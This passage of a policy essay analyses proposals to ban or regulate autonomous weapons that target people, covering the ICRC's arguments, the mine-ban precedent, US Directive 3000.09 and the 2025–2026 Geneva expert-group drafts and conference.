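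One way to set the standard is to compare the weapon with soldiers. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, object that critics of autonomous weapons assume soldiers reliably follow the law. They describe how, in Afghanistan, American soldiers saw women cutting grass with sickles and mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers also thought the women were men, because they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. They killed one and injured four, who were aged between 6 and 17. Trabucco and Heller also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed.

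Trabucco and Heller summarise the more optimistic case of the roboticist Ron Arkin, who thinks advanced autonomous weapons could save so many civilians that using them would be morally required. Arkin argues that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can take risks to gather information before shooting. He also argues that it does not feel fear, hatred or exhaustion, or ignore evidence that contradicts prior expectations. He expects machines to have better sensors than people, to combine information from more sources faster, and to report violations by the soldiers they work with.

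The evidence of human error is good, and it weakens any argument that a machine must be nearly perfect. But it does not show that machines would make fewer errors, and Trabucco and Heller call their own comparison impressionistic and ask for systematic research. Some of the claimed advantages of machines are also doubtful. A classifier trained mostly on military vehicles can develop a bias toward labelling vehicles as military, although Trabucco and Heller write that a machine would not assume a vehicle was military just because it expected to find the enemy. A software fault may also cause every drone that runs the classifier to make the same mistake.

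### Whether a target profile can capture context

The ICRC argues that no general profile can cover the infinite number of ways people move and behave in war. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, similarly treats distinction as requiring both recognition and judgement based on awareness of the situation. In a later article, which Trabucco and Heller quote, Winter thought that machines had succeeded at observation and recognition but still lagged behind people in judgement. That supports the ICRC's premise about the machines of the time, but not the stronger claim that no profile could ever be good enough. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the broader idea that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding.

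The most practical reply is that the weapon could attack in a few clear cases and hold fire in all others, so it would not have to interpret every situation. Trabucco and Heller, drawing on the lawyer Marco Sassòli, support limiting it to categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. For wars against fighters without uniforms, Wood suggests a cautious rule based on whether a person is armed and is directing their weapon at soldiers or protected people.

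If this works, the ICRC's requirement of stable status is too strict, because only the link between the profile and the status has to be stable. The bus in the ICRC's example still matches its profile after it has regained protection. A civilian who stops shooting at soldiers may also regain protection, but he stops matching the profile "person shooting at soldiers" at the same time, so the profile remains accurate. The argument about changing status succeeds only if no usable profile can track those changes, so it depends on the claim about context.

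Holding fire in uncertain cases also has limits, because it helps only if the software can detect the uncertainty. A rifle detector may correctly identify a man's rifle with high confidence while having no information about whether he is a farmer. Wood's rule is better because shooting at soldiers is much stronger evidence than carrying a rifle. It can still fail, because a civilian who shoots at marauding soldiers to defend his family is not directly participating in hostilities under the ICRC's Guidance. The rule would also spare many lawful targets. Wood acknowledges that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay bombs are hard for a machine to recognise.

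### A trench and a town

Suppose a commander wants to send drones to attack enemy fighters for half an hour. In one case, the fighters are uniformed soldiers defending a trench in open country that civilians have left. In the other, they wear ordinary clothes and hold a town where thousands of people still live.

| What the commander must judge at activation | Trench | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Could a civilian match the profile? | Rarely, if someone strays into the area | Often, unless the profile covers only people who are shooting |
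| Will a lawful target stay a lawful target? | Yes, unless the soldier surrenders or is incapacitated | Less reliably, since a civilian's participation may end within minutes |
| How many bystanders might a strike kill? | Probably none | Unknown, because the weapon chooses the street and the house |

The ICRC's argument is strong in the town. The last row would be a problem even for a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter. The weapon might correctly identify a man shooting from the window of a crowded block of flats, but the commander would not have weighed the likely deaths of the families around him. Wood agrees that when there is no fighting, a machine will probably be practically unable to tell such fighters from civilians, but adds that people have the same difficulty. Wood's rule about shooting might still allow a few uses, such as defending a surrounded patrol against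 people firing from buildings known to contain no civilians.

In the trench, the argument is much weaker, because a soldier keeps the same status unless he becomes hors de combat. Suppose that one soldier in 1,000 is wounded, falls seriously ill or tries to surrender in an hour of quiet, compared with one in five in an hour of assault. Half an hour after activation, 0.05% of the soldiers would have become protected in the quiet trench, but about 11% would have during the assault. Soldiers' status is therefore more likely to change during an assault, which is when the army is most likely to want the drones, and the drones' own strikes make such changes more likely.

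But an artillery shell cannot recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier either, and the law does not for that reason forbid shelling a defended trench. Under the Rendulic rule, on which Wood relies, artillery crews are judged only on what they could reasonably know. To justify banning the drones but not the shells, the ICRC needs a further premise.

One possible argument for the ban is that a drone's camera can record raised hands before the drone strikes, so it is reasonable to expect users to make the drone respond to them. Another is that sending drones in large numbers could leave no survivors and so amount to denial of quarter. Both are good reasons to forbid drones that ignore surrender, but neither would justify banning a drone that reliably recognised surrender, if engineers could build one.

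### From a risk to a ban

Wood objects more broadly that existing law already forbids the unlawful uses. The principle of distinction governs how people use weapons, so a weapon that would be unlawful in the town may be lawful in the trench. On this view, commanders should assess each deployment, as they do with bombs, which cannot distinguish between people.

The ICRC partly accepts this. It says weapons treaties have never been limited to weapons that are always unlawful, and that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous ones. A clear ban would settle the disagreement, and developers would know what they may build. In August 2026 the ICRC added that these weapons could spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. These arguments could justify a ban even if the weapon were lawful in the trench, because they concern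 what else might happen after states develop it.

The choice between a ban and case-by-case assessment depends partly on how well commanders would judge. Suppose armies consider 100 deployments against people, of which 40 would be lawful. If commanders approve 36 of these and, by mistake, 12 of the 60 unlawful ones, a quarter of the deployments that go ahead are unlawful. A ban would prevent all 48. Its value would depend on how much harm the 12 unlawful deployments would have done and on what the armies used instead in the other 36. If they used drones with human pilots, the ban might do little harm, but if they used heavy artillery, it might lead to more deaths than it prevented.

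States could instead allow autonomous weapons to target people only in defined areas without civilians. The ICRC already wants a similar limit for autonomous weapons that attack objects. Such a rule would allow the weapons in the trench but not in the town. But armies could then develop and stockpile them, and preventing their use elsewhere would be much harder.

The ICRC leaves its ethical objections out of the legal argument, though they would support a ban even in the trench. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Trabucco and Heller reply that if machines came to follow the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean accepting more deaths so that humans did the killing. This objection is strong if machines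 do follow the law better, but the evidence does not yet show that they do.

### The anti-personnel mine ban

The ICRC's main precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Before that, a 1980 protocol restricted the use of mines, and a 1996 protocol added requirements such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stay active. Most states decided these restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" in the ICRC's 2026 proposal comes from the mine ban.

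An anti-personnel mine is a good comparison for the first half of the ICRC's argument, because the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The Mine Ban Treaty also shows that states can ban a weapon that targets people while keeping a similar one that targets vehicles. The earlier protocols on mines are evidence that detailed rules on careful use can fail to protect civilians.

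The comparison with mines is weaker for the harm they cause. Mines can kill civilians decades after a war, but a drone that flies for half an hour and then explodes is gone before civilians return. A camera can also detect a uniform, which a pressure plate cannot. These differences matter most in the trench. In the town, where uniforms don't help identify fighters, a drone that attacked anyone carrying a rifle would be more like a mine, though it could also search for people to attack.

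A ban would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can examine a mine's fuse to see whether a person's weight would set it off, but a drone built to attack tanks might need only new software to attack people. The ICRC tries to deal with this by covering weapons "designed or used" against people. Some cases remain borderline, such as whether a target profile for motorcycles, which soldiers in Ukraine ride into battle, represents a vehicle or a person. The ICRC's separate proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would exclude ordinary motorcycles in either case.

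The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people before these weapons become common, not after decades of use, as happened with anti-personnel mines. Its precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had fielded them. That ban shows that states can act early, but its purpose was to prevent a particularly cruel injury, not mistakes about whom to attack. The ICRC also says that its proposal reflects present practice, in which autonomous weapons attack objects. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August that fully autonomous weapons were not known to have been used against people. If the unconfirmed claim about Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar is true, this may already be out of date.

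More than 160 states have joined the mine treaty, but Trabucco and Heller call it a "pyrrhic victory". They say that nearly every state that has made, traded or used anti-personnel mines has refused to ratify it or rejected a complete ban. That claim is too strong, since Britain, France and Italy all made such mines and joined. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving.

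The ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential enemies do, but points out that the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since the treaty. This suggests that a ban can do good even if the major powers don't join. Autonomous weapons may be a harder case, because an army that expects its enemy to jam its drones has a strong reason to want drones that can attack without an operator.

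## Human control in the US directive and the Geneva draft rules

The ICRC has proposed banning the use of autonomous weapons against people. Most of the rules that states have written so far allow such weapons but require people to keep some control over them. How much this control helps with a disputed legal category depends on what people must control, and on whether they must control it only before they activate the weapon or also while it searches for targets.

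### From a campaign phrase to draft treaty wording

In 2013 Article 36, a campaign group named after the protocol's rule on weapons reviews, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group uses the phrase as "a placeholder" for the recognition that people need some capacity for control, rather than as a finished standard.

In a later paper, Article 36 proposed four elements of such control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the technology, the intended outcome and the context. People should be able to judge, act and intervene in time. Someone should be accountable. The group also worried that human legal judgement could become meaningless if lawyers construed "an attack" more and more broadly. For example, a commander who treated a month of drone patrols over a province as one attack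 would make a single legal judgement for everyone the drones might encounter.

States took up the idea but kept changing the wording. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* reports earlier wording from the Geneva talks, in which an operator or commander exercises judgement "over the operational context". The talks' Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version treated human control and judgement as essential. By December 2025 the wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and by September 2026 it was "control and human judgment".

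### The US directive

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department revised it on 25 January 2023, and that edition still appears to be current. The Congressional Research Service (2026) used the directive's definitions in a March primer for Congress, and Sari (2026) cites the 2023 edition in a working paper on target selection.

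The US government told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "judgment" in the directive means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The term does not mean steering the weapon or approving each target.

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. It covers fully autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. An operator can watch and halt a supervised weapon's engagements. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A bill in the U.S. Congress would define semi-autonomous weapons in almost the same words.

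The US directive requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or get more input from the operator. If machine learning changes how it operates, it must be tested again. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development begins, and from a similar panel before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

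These requirements are demanding, but they depend on how much the machine does, not on how hard the legal category is to apply. A new drone that hunts radars would need senior review, although radars are among the easiest targets to classify. A guided missile fired at four men whom an analyst has mistaken for fighters would not need that review, because an operator selected the men.

The directive also does not define a lawful human target. It requires compliance with the law of war, which American forces apply as the department's manual describes it. A weapon could therefore pass every test and still attack a cook who has sworn loyalty to an armed group, even though the ICRC's Guidance protects such a person.

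### Whether the law requires a judgement about each target

In 2025 the Geneva chair asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel gave one of the clearest negative answers during the final week of talks in 2026, in response to a draft paragraph that would have required people to determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would be lawful. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records Israel's objection that the law does not require a human determination for each use. In Israel's view, the law requires a lawful outcome, and people can exercise judgement beforehand through the weapon's design, operating limits and mission planning.

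The ICRC partly agreed, telling the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". Neither delegation claimed that a person must approve every target. Singapore's example of air defence shows why such a rule would be hard to justify, since incoming threats can arrive within seconds and a person may have no time to intervene meaningfully.

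No article of the protocol expressly requires anyone to judge each target, so the view that no one has to is probably right as a reading of the text. But article 57 does require "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not protected. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object selected. If so, a commander who has checked only the target profile must also check the individual target whenever that is feasible.

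How much a commander learns by checking the target profile depends on the category. Almost everything that sends out a particular air-defence signal is a military radar, so verifying the signal comes close to verifying each target. But in a district where 70% of the people carrying rifles are civilians, verifying that the weapon detects rifles establishes very little about anyone it will attack.

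### The draft of December 2025

The expert group's draft of 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins its operative rules with prohibitions. States may not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. They may not target civilians or civilian objects. The draft does not define "civilian", so a state that counts an armed group's cook as a member of the group would not regard killing him as a breach.

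Under the central clause, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. States "should" ensure this through several measures, four of which are directly relevant to legal categories.

Under the clause, states should limit the scale of an operation, including its target types, area, duration and number of engagements. A limit on target types could be very useful, but the clause does not specify which types are acceptable. "T-72 tanks" and "members of armed groups" are both types of target, but only the second requires the weapon to apply a disputed legal category.

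Under the Geneva draft rules, a system should not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would stop a weapon from widening its own definition of a target. But the draft does not define "significantly". If a weapon lowered its own threshold for classifying a truck as a troop carrier, it would attack more civilian trucks, but a state could argue that the mission was the same because the target was still "troop carrier".

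States should keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". Read literally, this would exclude people as targets, but it is only a recommendation. "Military objects" is also a looser term than the protocol's "military objectives". It might cover only things like tanks and radars, or also include a hotel that soldiers are using for a night.

A person should assess the legal obligations, particularly those raised by the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. This leaves a lawyer or commander to decide which legal category a target falls into, but each state's lawyers would apply that state's own rules.

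Other clauses apply throughout the weapon's life. States should review new weapons and any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. They should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and take steps to counter bias in its data and people's tendency to trust its output too much. They must also have an effective internal process for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. If investigators find out who the dead were, they could provide the independently established facts that are usually missing when checking a classifier's labels.

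The table compares what three texts require of people at each stage.

| Text | Before activation | While the weapon operates | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's elements | The user understands the technology and the context | People judge and act in time, and can potentially intervene | Someone is accountable |
| US directive | Officials test and review the weapon, and a commander decides how to use it | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, stops, or asks for input | Testers examine it again if it has changed |
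| December 2025 draft | A person assesses the law and limits the targets, area, duration and number of engagements | People can switch it off in time, or it disables itself | The state investigates possible violations |

The US directive and the December draft both allow a weapon to operate with nobody watching. Article 36's version comes closer to requiring someone to be present, though "potential" to intervene is a weak condition too.

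### What changed in September 2026

Before the expert group adopted its final report on 4 September, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the new definition of an autonomous weapon. In the United Nations transcript, he distinguishes a "specific group of targets" that the people conducting the attack determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses targets within a class set by people can still fall under the definition.

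This resembles the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and one kind of case remains hard to classify. Suppose software generates a list of 500 suspected fighters, an officer approves it in bulk, and drones hunt the people on it. The officer could claim to have determined a specific group, but a critic could answer that the software determined it and the officer only signed. The chair's word "themselves" supports the critic, but an army that wanted to avoid the rules could require officers to click on each name.

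Another part of the definition could bring such software under review. As Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!, the definition depends on what a combination of components can do. Data systems that are not weapons may therefore count as part of one if they can feed into its targeting, and states might then have to review them under article 36 of the protocol. This would be an improvement for a disputed category, because the database, rather than the drone, often determines who counts as a fighter.

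The adopted phrase is "control and human judgment", which reverses the order of the earlier "human judgment and control". Israel supported the change because the earlier phrase might suggest continuous human control over the system. The United Kingdom thought that control of a weapon involves more than human mechanisms. Norway and Pakistan preferred the old order. Pakistan argued that if only judgment is called human, readers may conclude that a machine could control itself.

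Whether control has to continue after activation matters more than the order of the words. Norway feared that the chair's proposed paragraph would make a determination before activation sufficient, although the protocol's duty of constant care may require people to reassess as circumstances change. Ireland and Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Singapore considered this impossible for fast air defence. Norway replied that it did not mean constant control, only that if the law requires a judgement at a certain time, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

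Norway's reply is persuasive, and its wording would matter most for people whose status can change. Suppose a commander learns ten minutes into a mission that the armed men at a crossroads are villagers guarding against looters. Under Norway's wording, the commander would need a way to relay this to the weapon. If an earlier good-faith determination were enough, an army could send a drone with no radio and still comply. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the adopted wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

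**Military objectives.** By the final week, the working draft no longer contained an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature or the limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC asked for both to be restored, and Nigeria and Norway also wanted the limit on engagements back. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair presented the report to the committee preparing the November conference a week after its adoption. His summary mentions neither provision, but this is only modest evidence that they were left out of the final text, since he was condensing a long document.

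At another United Nations session, states disagreed over the standard the technology should meet, according to the transcript. The ICRC proposed adding "representativeness" to the paragraph on testing, with support from Mexico and Singapore. Mexico also welcomed a requirement for weapons to be predictable, explainable and traceable. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", while the United Kingdom suggested "sufficiently" and wanted to drop "traceable". The chair later said that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. On its own, this is weaker than requiring predictability, because an army can understand that a weapon is unpredictable.

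The December draft called for a review after a modification with a "significant" impact. Mexico was concerned about the word "substantial", and the United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to weapons lawyers. Under any of these words, it is unclear whether monthly retraining on new footage needs a review. Ukraine, which has more recent experience with such weapons than most states, wanted a clear distinction between new and modified systems. It also wanted the duty to reduce bias to be a "must" instead of a "should".

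Several observers thought the result was weaker than the drafts. Morales's *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026) describes a text that defines the weapons but weakens control over them, and *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, reports that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes brought by a few delegations at the last minute, but it still wanted negotiations to start from the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

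### The November 2026 conference

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. They work by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will wait until the drafting ends to decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

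| Participants | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the call for a binding protocol |
| Switzerland, which presided | Defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" |
| ICRC and Stop Killer Robots | Criticised the lack of an immediate mandate for a treaty |

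European states were divided. Austria had warned in September that another mandate limited to discussion would solve nothing. The United Kingdom welcomed the report but asked for a way forward that could "command broad support". Russia had told the same meeting that human control was important, but insisted that each state should decide what form it takes. China wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone.

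Support for negotiations has grown. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 such states, including 66 members of the convention, or about half of its membership. In November it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The November count used a broader criterion, so it does not show that another 28 states accepted the draft.

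The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and few states have opposed its resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted one by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against and the United States in favour. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States among those opposed. These resolutions are not binding. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines, but some of the states whose armies are most likely to use the weapons would probably not join.

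The argument about a ban has continued since the conference. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, again calls for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### Which measures address a disputed category

The number of wrongful strikes in an operation is

*W* = *n* × *q*,

where *n* is the number of strikes and *q* is the share that are wrongful. Limits on the number of engagements and on duration reduce *n*. Most of the hard questions about legal categories concern *q*.

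Suppose a weapon applies the US manual perfectly and attacks equal numbers of four kinds of people: guards defending a weapons store, drivers taking ammunition to a firing position, lookouts at an ambush, and cooks who have sworn loyalty to the group. Under the ICRC's Guidance, the attacks on the cooks are wrongful, so *q* is 25%, or 10 of every 40 strikes. Limiting the weapon to eight strikes would reduce the number of wrongful strikes to two, but *q* would still be 25%. Under the US manual, *q* would be zero with or without the limit, so American investigators who followed the manual would find nothing to correct.

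| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | The weapon no longer has to classify human targets | How to classify objects, and harm to people near them |
| Only military objectives by nature | Excludes objects that become targets through use, purpose or location | Whether a bridge or factory can be military by nature |
| Limits on duration and number of strikes, and an off switch | Fewer wrongful strikes | The share of strikes that are wrongful |
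| Representative data and checks for bias | Fewer recognition errors | Which label is correct |
| Predictability | The commander knows what the weapon will attack | Whether the law allows the attack |
| Human judgement and legal review | A responsible person applies the law | Whose reading of the law |

The first two measures keep most disputed categories out of the weapon's task. They do not resolve the disputes, and they would also prevent some lawful attacks. A limit on area can reduce *q* as well as *n* if it confines the weapon to a place without civilians, such as a trench in empty country. In a town, the limit reduces the danger but does not remove it.

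Predictable behaviour and representative training data do not ensure that a weapon identifies fighters correctly. A weapon that attacks everyone carrying a rifle is more predictable than one that tries to identify who is fighting, but in many places it would kill more civilians. A classifier trained on footage of every kind of person in a war zone would still mark cooks as targets if annotators had labelled them as fighters.

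In the last row of the table, the Geneva texts leave the definition to each state. This is hard to avoid, because an expert group that needed three years for its elements is unlikely to settle by 2028 what direct participation in hostilities means. The group could instead require states to disclose which definition they use. The December draft encourages states to voluntarily exchange their practices on legal reviews, which the United Kingdom saw as the clause's particular value. This exchange could include the rules that annotators follow, with answers to a standard set of cases such as the cook, the bomb-maker and the farmer who laid a mine yesterday.

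Armies would object that an enemy could use the answers to see which of its members were safe from attack, but fighters can already read the US manual, the Israeli judgment and the ICRC's Guidance. Disclosure would let allies see before a joint operation that one of them was going to attack the cook, though it would not protect him. Reviewers could also check whether a weapon follows its own state's definition.
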